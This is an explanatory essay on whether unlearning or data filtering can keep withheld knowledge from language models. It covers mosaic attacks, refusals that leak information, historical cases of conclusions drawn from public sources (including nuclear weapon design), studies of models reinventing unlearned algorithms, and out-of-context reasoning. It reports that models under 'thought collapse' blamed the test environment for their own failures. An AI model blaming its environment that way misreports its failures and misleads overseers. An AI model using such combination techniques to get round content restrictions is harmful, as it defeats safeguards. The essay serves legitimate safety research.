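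A developer could instead teach the model that a subject is off limits, but Shumailov and colleagues object that such a model would probably still be open to mosaic attacks, that the developer has to foresee the harmful uses, and that refusals can themselves give information away. For example, if a model refuses questions about an animal only when it fits the description of a tiger, a refusal confirms that the user has the description right.

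They would like a way to limit what a model can reason about, whatever the prompt contains, but leave this as an open problem. Triantafillou returned to it with other colleagues in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026). They argue that developers should set hard limits on a model's behaviour that hold even when people try to get around them. They treat this as a separate goal from alignment, which they see as more dependent on context and preferences. They sort the available controls into three layers over the model's life, including control of the training data.

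Cooper and colleagues doubt that any single method can produce a model that does everything except one forbidden thing. They compare a language model to a personal computer. Nobody can prevent all misuse of a computer without giving up the flexibility that makes it useful. They contrast the computer with a toaster, which can't be used to design a weapon but has few uses besides making toast.

### Who is responsible for the conclusion

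Shumailov and colleagues ask who is responsible when a harmless fact is all someone needs to reach a harmful conclusion. They compare this to an old philosophical question about whether to attribute an act to the person who carries it out, the person who orders it, the manufacturer of the tool or its designer. They don't choose between these answers.

In the tiger example, the developer provided a model that knows about cats and stripes, and the user provided the definition, perhaps from a web page that someone else wrote. Asking whose contribution was necessary doesn't help much, because the conclusion may need all of them. If the model had learned about stripes from a single children's book about zebras, the book's author would have made a necessary contribution too, but nobody would blame the author.

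Intention and foresight seem better grounds for dividing responsibility. The user knows what conclusion they want, while the developer often can't predict what a harmless fact will make possible. Shumailov and colleagues stress that it is hard to work out how pieces of knowledge interact, and therefore hard to trace a model's behaviour to something a particular user supplied. That counts against holding the developer responsible for every combination. But a developer can foresee that some users will try to supply what it removed, so it can't rely on the removal as a complete defence. Shumailov and colleagues conclude only that unlearning should not be the sole means of enforcing a content policy, since different people can introduce the knowledge. The reasonable-effort standard that Cooper and colleagues recommend would fit this view, because it is based on the steps developers took and how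 they responded to a failure.

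## Conclusions people drew from open sources before AI

People drew unpublished conclusions from public sources long before language models could. In 1986 an information scientist connected two sets of medical papers and proposed a treatment that neither set mentioned. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory had young physicists design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets, and in 1979 a magazine writer worked out an account of the hydrogen bomb. The records of these cases show more clearly than most what people had to bring to the sources to reach their conclusions.

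### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In Raynaud's disease, cold makes blood vessels in the fingers contract until blood stops flowing. Don Swanson of the University of Chicago found a possible treatment in the library, though he was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* credits him with the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning published knowledge that goes unnoticed because the specialists who each know part of it are unaware of one another.

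*EpiphaNet*, a paper on a search tool for biomedical researchers, recounts how he did it:

1. He searched the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous (thick) and their red blood cells unusually stiff.
2. He then searched for papers on these properties of blood, leaving out any whose titles mentioned Raynaud's.
3. Some of those papers reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.

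Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, an idea nobody had proposed in print. He drew on 25 articles about fish oil and the blood, and 34 about the blood and Raynaud's. No citations connected the two groups, so following the references in one would not have led a reader to the other.

Researchers call this the A-B-C scheme. Here A is Raynaud's, B is the changes in the blood, and C is fish oil. One literature links A with B, another links B with C, and the new idea is the link between A and C. This is a compositional derivation, like working out the Lantern Museum's closing day from three notices, but the logic is weaker. The notices rule out every day except Tuesday, while the medical papers don't establish whether thick blood causes Raynaud's or results from it, or whether fish oil changes the blood enough to matter. Swanson therefore had a hypothesis that could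 only be checked by testing it on patients.

Researchers at Albany Medical College reported such a test in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take capsules of fish oil or olive oil, then exposed their hands to cold and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease. Among these patients, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil.

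In a letter the same year, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson cited an early report of this trial as support for his method. The support is modest. The researchers put the probability of a difference like five against one arising by chance at 5%, but Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for groups this small, gives about 16%. They also expected fish oil to help partly because it improves how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, which was not Swanson's reason. The result therefore supports his conclusion more than it supports the reasoning behind it.

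### One candidate among a thousand

The difficulty was in knowing which 59 articles to read together, since the link between them is not hard to see once they are collected. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* gives an idea of how large that problem is. It used a program to list everything that shared intermediate links with Raynaud's, and ranked the candidates by how many links they shared. Fish oil came 1,025th. Ranking by the statistical strength of the links instead moved it down to 1,512th. Magnesium, which Swanson later connected with migraine in the same way, came 166th and 458th on the corresponding lists for migraine.

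These ranks probably exaggerate the difficulty for a person, since someone with medical knowledge could quickly dismiss many of the candidates. The difficulty also depends on how Swanson came to fish oil. In open discovery, a researcher starts from A alone and looks for an unknown C, while in closed discovery the researcher already has A and C in mind and looks for the B that joins them. The account in *EpiphaNet* reads like open discovery, but the ranking paper states that Swanson did not work that way in these cases. If he already suspected fish oil, he never had to choose it from a thousand candidates, and the hard part was coming to suspect it.

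He did this more than once. *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling* describes his 1990 strategy as trial and error guided by the A-B-C scheme, and credits it with the magnesium link and another between a growth hormone and an amino acid. That makes it unlikely that he simply made one lucky guess, although a list of successes leaves out failed searches.

### The Nth Country Experiment

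In 1960 France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon. American analysts began to speak of the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of others would follow, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, ran an experiment to find out how far a country could get toward a nuclear weapon without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has assembled most of what is known about the experiment.

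The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics and knew little about nuclear weapons. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Their task was to produce a "credible" design for a weapon that would give a small nation more weight in its foreign relations. The laboratory gave them security clearances because American law treats a nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even from library books. But they had to avoid classified information, and could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. The managers feared that a raised eyebrow in conversation might show the physicists whether they were on the right track.

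Besides reading, the physicists could use the laboratory's computers and its unclassified technical support. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could also describe a test they wanted to run, and anonymous weapons designers would calculate the result and send it back. A small country working alone would have had to run the tests itself or do without. The physicists also knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the wartime programme had not known. Dobson later called this their big advantage.

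The laboratory had planned on one year. The team finished its draft report in December 1966 and held a "hypothetical test", on paper, in April 1967, about three years after the start. The team worked part-time, and the Archive puts total effort at three person-years. These physicists chose the harder of two known types of weapon, partly because they found it more appealing, so a team in more of a hurry might have needed less time. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who reviewed the design for the laboratory, remarked that a government might care more about quick results.

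### How the laboratory judged the design

Officials treated the experiment as a success. A State Department announcement at the time called the result a workable design. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the report, said at later briefings that the experiment had succeeded and that its success was not classified, although nearly everything else about it was. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told him the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. Journalists have mostly accepted this verdict. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) presented the experiment as proof that three such physicists could design a working bomb.

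The historian Alex Wellerstein is more sceptical. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012), he points to the few sentences of Eby and Germain's review that the censors left in. The laboratory's detailed calculations did not match some of the team's numbers, and the reviewers thought that confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence that the design was a success, though nobody can be sure that it failed. He suspects it would have yielded a few kilotons at most, if anything.

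When Wellerstein wrote, the best evidence on the other side was Frank's remark as Dobson remembered it. The documents the Archive published in 2025 are stronger evidence because they record what officials said at the time. But the officials' reasons remain classified, and nobody ever built or tested the device. The experiment is good evidence that capable newcomers can work from open sources to a design that experts take seriously. It is unknown whether the design would have worked, or how much of it depended on the test results the experts sent back.

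Building a weapon also takes much more than a design. The Archive regards access to the nuclear material as the greatest barrier. The experiment's report estimated that a plant to produce the material would cost $60 million and need several hundred people to run it. Builders would also need practical skill, which a paper design does not provide.

When the Department of Energy released the report, its reviewers removed the entire bibliography, which according to Nautilus ran to four pages. Anyone could read the listed works in a library, but the reviewers evidently thought that knowing which works to read was worth protecting.

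### Classification by compilation

American law has a general rule for such cases. Section 1.7(e) of President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The order is still in force. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, described it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as defining the rules.

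The second condition almost defines compositional derivation. If the Lantern Museum's closing day were a matter of national security, an official could classify a file containing all three notices, because together they identify Tuesday and no single notice does. A file containing only the museum's leaflet would not meet the condition, since the leaflet states the day. Under the order, the official would also have to be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do, and could not classify the file if there were significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

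The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A government analyst who combines three public reports may therefore be creating a secret, but the order doesn't apply to a private citizen who combines the same reports at home.

Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it, and makes no exception for data that a private person has worked out. This is why the physicists at Livermore needed clearances. In 1979 the government used the same law against a magazine.

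### The *Progressive* case

Howard Morland was a freelance writer who specialised in energy and nuclear weapons. In February 1979 he finished an article for *The Progressive* called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined, and the government sued to stop publication.

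The government argued that it could restrict even information from the public domain if combining it created a danger of immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine replied that anyone who searched diligently could find what Morland had found, that other nations already had the information or could get it, and that the feared harm was conjecture. On 26 March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), District Judge Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical parts of the article. As far as he knew, it was the first time an American court had restrained a publication in this way.

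Warren found that the article contained important concepts that he could not find in public sources, so he did not have to rule on combinations of public facts, though the decision is often taken as such a ruling. No higher court settled the matter. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. The Progressive*, other newspapers published the information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979.

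### Arguments for and against restricting a combination

The best argument for restriction is that combining public facts takes work that the separate facts do not contain. Warren observed that Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant, to ask the right questions and to guess well. A reader of the finished article would benefit from that work without being able to do it. Warren thought the article could give a medium-sized nation a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and many scientists. His example of a blind alley was a French team in the late 1930s that left an elementary idea out of its equations for a nuclear chain reaction. No other physicist noticed for about a year.

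Warren answered the objection that other countries would eventually develop a hydrogen bomb by saying that a delay can be valuable in itself. He also reasoned that a later court could correct a wrongly granted injunction, whereas wrongly refusing one could lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. This comparison accounts for how bad each mistake would be but not how likely. Without some threshold of probability, it would justify suppressing almost anything with a remote connection to a catastrophe.

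But restricting a combination leaves its ingredients available. The restriction does little to stop a government with good physicists, who can repeat the derivation, and does most to stop people who could not have done it themselves. Enforcing it can also reveal information. When the Department of Energy declared parts of Morland's article secret, it revealed to anyone following the news that he had got something right, much as a model's refusal can confirm a user's guess. The magazine also wanted to show that secrecy gave the public a false sense of security. Warren saw no need for technical details in that debate, but without them readers had to take the magazine's word that a reporter could find the secret.

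The hardest problem for any general rule is that dangerous combinations look like useful ones. Swanson applied his method to both migraine and the literature on viruses as weapons, and a rule against connecting separate bodies of research would have prohibited both. In the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists foresaw a similar difficulty with recombinant DNA, which might one day produce findings too dangerous to publish while also raising questions that the public needed to discuss. The federation urged the two sides to settle out of court, and Warren offered them a panel of mediators before he issued the injunction.

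### What the sources did not supply

In all three cases, drawing the conclusion required both access to the sources and the rarer ability to select the right ones. Fish oil competed with a thousand other candidates, Warren stressed the skill of recognising what was relevant, and the government still withholds a reading list of publicly available works. A language model could take over some of this work if it can combine hints scattered across many documents.

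Only some of the people in these cases had rare training. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done what the Livermore team did, Frank suggested that they could not, because these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. But Swanson made a medical discovery without being a physician, and Morland was a journalist. Skill at searching and judging a literature may sometimes replace training in the subject. None of the cases had a comparison group of less able people with the same sources, so they cannot show how much ability was necessary.

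The Livermore team and Morland knew that what they were looking for existed, so they could treat a dead end as their own mistake rather than a sign that the goal was impossible. Swanson may not have had a known goal. The nuclear cases are therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could find a danger that nobody has yet imagined. Time also mattered, but three person-years of work is little for a state, though it may be a lot for an individual.

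Tests were the hardest thing to come by in the two cases that needed them. Swanson's hypothesis went untested until doctors gave fish oil to 32 patients, too few to settle it. The Livermore physicists believed their design was credible without a test. Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing such a weapon is being confident that it will work, and that the United States and the Soviet Union got that confidence from thousands of test explosions, which open sources could not have provided.

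## Reinventing algorithms after recall was suppressed

The Livermore physicists knew little about nuclear weapons when they started, so most of their design must have come from reading and reasoning. Testing a language model this way on a famous discovery is harder, because the discovery is in its training data. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* by making models unlearn one well-known algorithm at a time and then giving them a problem that needs it. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a kind of problem, such as finding the shortest route between two towns. The first version of the study, from April 2026, covers ten algorithms, and the October revision covers twenty.

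### A reward for revealing nothing

Training a new model on data that never mentioned the algorithm would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues altered finished models. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more probable. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm, and a second language model judged them. In the October version, an answer scored 1 if it was readable and revealed no knowledge of the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training reinforced answers that scored above their question's average, while a retain loss protected the model's performance on other material.

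Some questions named the algorithm and asked what it does, and others described a problem and asked how to solve it. The judge gave 0 to any correct account of the algorithm's central steps, even if the model left out the name or presented the steps as a new idea.

At first almost every answer scored 0, so training had no better answers to favour. Zhao and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 examples of not knowing the algorithm. To make these sound like the model's own writing, they replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, recorded the model's puzzled reply, and then put the real name back.

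They measured success by the forgetting rate, the share of test answers that reveal nothing about the algorithm. In the April version, each model's average rate was between 96% and 100%. As with other unlearning scores, a high rate shows that recall was suppressed but doesn't establish whether the knowledge is absent.

### The programming test

The unlearned model then had to write a Python program for a problem that the missing algorithm solves. Zhao and colleagues wrote eight variants of each problem, at least one of which seems to replace a road network with altars joined by ley lines. For each algorithm and hint level, the model had 128 trials spread over the eight variants, each lasting up to 20 rounds. Across three models, twenty algorithms and all hint levels, there were 23,040 trials.

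To pass, a program had to give the right output within a time limit. Zhao and colleagues set the limit by timing a standard version of the algorithm eight times on each test case, taking the average for the slowest case and adding a tenth of a second. The limit excludes most slower methods, but a program can still pass by luck. For example, one task was to find the value that fills more than half of a list, and a model submitted a program that checked up to 64 pseudo-random entries. It passed every test, although it would fail on some lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore read every accepted program and rejected any that had passed by luck.

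After a failed submission, a verifier received the problem, the program and the error, and explained what had gone wrong without giving the solution. The verifier was normally the same unlearned model, so it brought in no outside knowledge.

The prompts gave either no hint, a short hint with the general idea, or a step-by-step description in words. Even the prompt without a hint specified how fast the algorithm had to be, which indicated to the model that such an algorithm exists. The Livermore physicists similarly knew that a bomb was possible.

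### Recovery rate and coverage

The recovery rate here is the share of the 128 trials that succeed (Deeb and Roger used the same term for a ratio of two accuracies). Coverage is the share of the twenty algorithms that a model recovers at least once. Coverage matters more if someone can try many times and recognise a correct answer. If they can't check answers, the recovery rate matters more, because one success among 127 failures is of little use.

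The October version tested two models of four billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family, one of which reasons at length before answering, and a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. Their coverage, in per cent, was:

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | Before unlearning, step-by-step hint | After unlearning, no hint | After unlearning, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
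| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85 | 85 | 30 | 80 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100 | 100 | 55 | 100 |

Without a hint, the unlearned Gemma recovered eleven of the twenty algorithms at least once, and neither unlearned Qwen model ever recovered any of the other nine. With a step-by-step hint, one model lost a single algorithm to unlearning and the other two lost none. This is close to what Shumailov and colleagues predicted for a model that gets the missing knowledge back in its prompt.

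### Dijkstra, Prim and Strassen

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one place to all others. Suppose one-way roads run from town 1 to towns 2 (10 km) and 3 (5 km), from town 3 to towns 2 (2 km) and 5 (9 km), from town 2 to town 4 (1 km), and from town 5 to town 4 (4 km). The algorithm starts at town 1 and always processes the remaining town nearest to it next. Town 3 comes first, and going through it shortens the route to town 2 from 10 km to 7 km and opens a 14 km route to town 5. Town 2 is now the nearest remaining town, and going through it gives an 8 km route to town 4. No later step shortens any of these routes.

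For N towns this takes about N² steps. Another method, Bellman-Ford, repeatedly checks every road and can take about N³ steps if most towns have direct roads to each other. With 1,000 towns, that is a billion steps instead of a million, and the program runs out of time.

The short hint for Dijkstra is to pick the unvisited place that seems closest to the start and use it to update the distances to its neighbours. This is the main idea of the algorithm, and the step-by-step hint mostly adds bookkeeping. In the April version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 22.7% of trials without a hint, 83.6% with the short one and 98.4% with the long one. So the main obstacle for this algorithm was finding the idea, which the model sometimes did by itself. In one such trial from the October version, it first wrote a program that treated all roads as equally long, then tried Bellman-Ford, which timed out.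 In the fourth round it tried scanning the remaining places for the nearest one, and the program passed. In a failed trial, the model was still submitting Bellman-Ford in the twentieth round and suggested that the time requirement might be a mistake.

Prim's algorithm finds the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. It starts from one town and repeatedly adds the cheapest road linking a connected town to an unconnected one. The same model never found the algorithm without a hint or with the short hint, but carried it out correctly in all 128 trials with the step-by-step description. Another small model, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral, found it in 19.5% of unhinted trials in the April version.

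Strassen's algorithm multiplies two square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The obvious method cuts each matrix into quarters and multiplies the quarters in eight pairs. Strassen's method needs only seven multiplications, of sums and differences of the quarters. Repeating this on smaller and smaller quarters reduces the number of multiplications for matrices with 1,024 rows from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. The short hint gives the goal of using fewer than eight multiplications on the quarters, but not the way to do it. The long hint lists all seven products and how to combine them.

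None of the three models in the April version solved Strassen at any hint level. Zhao and colleagues then gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking further training on the test problem itself, with a higher reward for faster correct programs, and it solved five of the eight variants with the long hint. In the October version, two models solved Strassen from the long hint alone. The models that succeeded already had the seven formulas, so these results show that a model can turn a description into a working program, but not whether it could have discovered the formulas.

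### Blocking only the name

Zhao and colleagues also tried a much lighter intervention that doesn't change the model's weights. They listed the word fragments a model uses to begin writing the algorithm's name, a misspelling of it, or the name of a related algorithm, and set the probability of those fragments to zero. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the list had 42 entries for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 100 for Gemma-4-12B.

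Blocking names lowered the average recovery rate without hints from 80.7% to 57.9% in the Qwen model and from 80.3% to 48.9% in Gemma. The effect varied widely between algorithms. Qwen still recovered Dijkstra's in 93% of trials, and its reasoning described the steps without the name. But its success on Stoer-Wagner, an algorithm for splitting a network in two by cutting its weakest links, fell from 69.5% to zero. Apparently, the models could rebuild simple algorithms from the problem but relied on the name to recall the rest of a complicated one.

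Difficulty ratings from Luogu, a Chinese programming site, fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues matched 18 of the algorithms to problems on the site, which rates difficulty on eight levels. When they blocked names, Qwen's average recovery rate fell from 93% to 86% for the twelve algorithms at levels 2 and 3, and from 71% to 21% for the six at levels 4 to 7.

The ratings measure how hard a problem is to solve, including the programming, so a method that is easy to write but hard to think of can get a low rating. Moore's voting algorithm finds the value that fills more than half of a list while storing only one candidate and a counter. The counter goes up when the next value matches the candidate and down when it doesn't, and when the counter is at zero, the next value becomes the candidate. The algorithm is rated only 2, yet in the April version the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking never found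 it unaided. With a short hint, the model succeeded in 87.5% of trials.

Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, did much better with names blocked. Each model recovered every algorithm in at least a fifth of that algorithm's trials, and the larger Gemma averaged 81% on the six harder algorithms, compared with 26% for the smaller one. But Zhao and colleagues did not make these models unlearn anything, so the results don't show whether the larger models are better at deriving a method or at remembering it without its name. Blocking words also reduced accuracy on other tasks, by an average across the four models of 3.7 points on a programming test and 6 points on a mathematics competition.

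### Thought collapse

When Zhao and colleagues removed the verifier, they observed what they call "thought collapse". From round to round, the models wrote less, considered fewer ideas and became more likely to blame the testing environment. At the end of one trial, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote that it was done trying and resubmitted the same failed program.

In the April version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate without hints was 9.5% with no verifier, 21.8% when it served as its own verifier, and 34.8% when DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model, was the verifier. DeepSeek-V3.2 had not unlearned the algorithms, so some of the last gain may come from knowledge of them that leaked into its explanations.

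Self-verification mostly made the model succeed more often on algorithms it could already find. The model recovered the same five of ten algorithms with and without its own feedback. In the October version, its coverage over 128 trials reached its final value in the first round. Starting afresh seems to be a better way to find a new idea than making a long series of corrections, which may only improve a program built on the wrong idea.

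### Memory, reasoning and damage

The unhinted results could overstate what the models can derive because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, leftover knowledge may have influenced the reinventions. Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments show how much knowledge can survive unlearning. Dijkstra's algorithm, the most persuasive example, also had the lowest forgetting rate in all three models in the October version. Zhao and colleagues trained another copy of the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking by distillation, which is meant to make unlearning more robust, and the copy could solve the same set of problems. This is some evidence against leftover memory, but weaker evidence than a test on a model that never saw the algorithm would provide.

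The models also still knew algorithms closely related to the one they had unlearned. Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms are almost the same, except that Dijkstra's compares total distances from the start and Prim's compares the lengths of single roads. A model that had unlearned only Dijkstra's still mentioned Prim's in its reasoning. Adapting Prim's algorithm into Dijkstra's requires inference, but much less than the original discovery did.

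Two other features of the experiment could make the models look less capable than they are. The reward penalized any correct account of the algorithm's central steps, even one presented as a fresh derivation, so the training discouraged the reasoning that the test required. A model that could work out the answer might therefore fail because it had learned to avoid it. Unlearning also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. In the April version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score on the mathematics competition fell from 81.3% to 77.0%, and Ministral's from 85.0% to 75.0%.

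Some failures were not caused by unlearning. Before unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved the Dijkstra problem in only 2.3% of trials without a hint, but in 89.8% with the short hint. The prompt asked for a brand-new approach, which may have led the model away from the obvious one. Neither Qwen model solved Strassen without a hint before unlearning, so their later failures on it are not evidence of lost knowledge.

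Since these errors bias the result in opposite directions, coverage of 30% to 55% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what such models could derive if they truly didn't know the algorithms. The figures also come from a single unlearning run for each model and algorithm. The effect of the step-by-step hints is much more reliable, because the hint contains the method and the result doesn't depend on how well the unlearning worked.

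### Open problems

A model cannot remember a complete solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls the result historically significant. In August, the company published ten more results with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, and that none of the ten had been peer reviewed.

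Announcements like these leave out how many problems the model failed on. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, therefore built a test with a fixed list of problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the 68 conjectures, which were all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access.

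GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. In less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Most of the other problems were attempted two to five times each, without success. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". Requiring proofs in Lean may hide some ability. When others formalised an 18-page argument about the unit-distance problem, it took 1.2 million lines of Lean because the Lean library lacked a deep result that the argument used.

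One of the five was a question Erdős had worked on since 1931. It concerns how small N can be if n whole numbers, none larger than N, are chosen so that no two different selections from them have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and 3, 5, 6 and 7 do slightly better because the largest is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the best known construction had reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that N can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

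The number of solved conjectures then rose quickly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's web page tracking the list, counted 17 by 29 October, including some from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI, so it does not measure any one model's performance. The page also reports that no model Epoch AI had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, which was before the first of these solutions.

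The models could not have recalled a full solution, but they may have combined known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that solutions to open problems often do this and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. That distinction matters less for withheld knowledge than for judging the models' originality, since a model can reach a withheld conclusion by combining what it already knows, without any new idea. Astra's repeated attempts are also evidence against recall. It proved one conjecture four times and disproved another six times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think each set contains three distinct arguments.

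### From programs and proofs to laboratories

Neither result shows what a model could derive in biology or chemistry after losing part of the subject. Zhao and colleagues removed a single algorithm from small models that kept the rest of computer science. Astra is far more capable, but it kept everything it had learned and also had a library. None of these studies removed a whole subject from a frontier model. Zhao and colleagues say their study leaves out forms of discovery such as proposing hypotheses and finding empirical laws, and Epoch AI warns that Erdős problems don't even represent all of mathematics.

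Both tests also stated the goal exactly and checked each attempt quickly and easily, so a model could fail many times and still be told when it had succeeded. In a laboratory, an experiment may take weeks, and a contaminated sample can make it fail even when the idea behind it is right. Success dropped without a verifier even though the models were still told whether each program had passed, which suggests that poor feedback would matter a great deal.

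A model with enough reasoning ability can work out Dijkstra's algorithm without further facts, because the algorithm's correctness follows from the definition of a shortest route. Swanson's idea that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's disease needed a trial, because the answer depends on how human bodies work. The need for such evidence may make some laboratory knowledge harder to rediscover than an algorithm, but only where the necessary measurements are hard to get. If they are in a published paper, the model can read them there.

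## Inferring a censored fact from hints across training documents

A filter that removes every document stating a fact may keep many that imply it, just as a search for closing days would miss the Lantern Museum's three notices. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that passed 91.58% of the documents in its main training set without closer review because they contained no more than two terms from a list of suspicious words. Documents that only hint at a fact may contain none of these terms, so the filter could miss them.

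Yoon and colleagues state that a model cannot generate information absent from its original training unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This is plausible for information that the training documents neither state nor imply. For implied information, whether the claim holds depends on whether a model can connect documents it learned from separately.

Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning. The model reaches a conclusion from what it learned in training, without seeing the evidence in its prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, adds that the reasoning steps happen inside the model, either while it computes the answer or gradually during training, and don't appear in the text. His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably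 combined her birth year, 1989, with the list of winners, since it is unlikely to have memorised the answer to such an odd question.

### A city identified from distances

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea of out-of-context reasoning to a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues. They trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot that speaks German, and the model answered in German when it played that chatbot, but the descriptions had stated that the chatbot speaks German. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first systematic test of whether a model can infer a fact that no training document states.

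Each task has a hidden value, z, which is used to produce both the training documents and the test questions. No document states z, and the questions look different from the documents, so the model can do well on the test only if it has learned z.

In the best-known task, z is the identity of a city. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements about a place called "City 50337", for example that it is 16,900 km from Sydney. A single document with that distance only places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A document giving the distance from a second city leaves at most two points where the circles cross, and a third usually settles which is right.

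The model learned about five such places at once: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each place it saw 5,045 examples, which gave distances and compass directions, mostly to 500 known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not identify a place from a close neighbour. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances and rounded them to the nearest hundred.

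The researchers then asked the models which city "City 50337" stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. Across ten training runs, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a common food in the city from five options, four of them from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

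The models learned the city's identity even though nobody rewarded them for naming it during training. Evans suggests that some of this reasoning takes place as the model finds a way to compress its training data. Treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris predicts thousands of distances that the model would otherwise have to memorise separately. It also connects "City 50337" to everything else the model knows about Paris.

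### Coins, functions and parities

The four other tasks tested whether this works for hidden values of other kinds.

In the coin task, each document reported one flip of one of four coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The favoured side came up 70% of the time in half of the training runs and 80% in the others. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to combine many documents. When asked whether the bias was 70% or 80%, every model leaned towards 80%. But models trained on 80% coins leaned further, and the researchers could use the strength of this preference to identify which bias 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had been trained on. GPT-4 could also tell biased coins from fair ones, which GPT-3.5 could not do.

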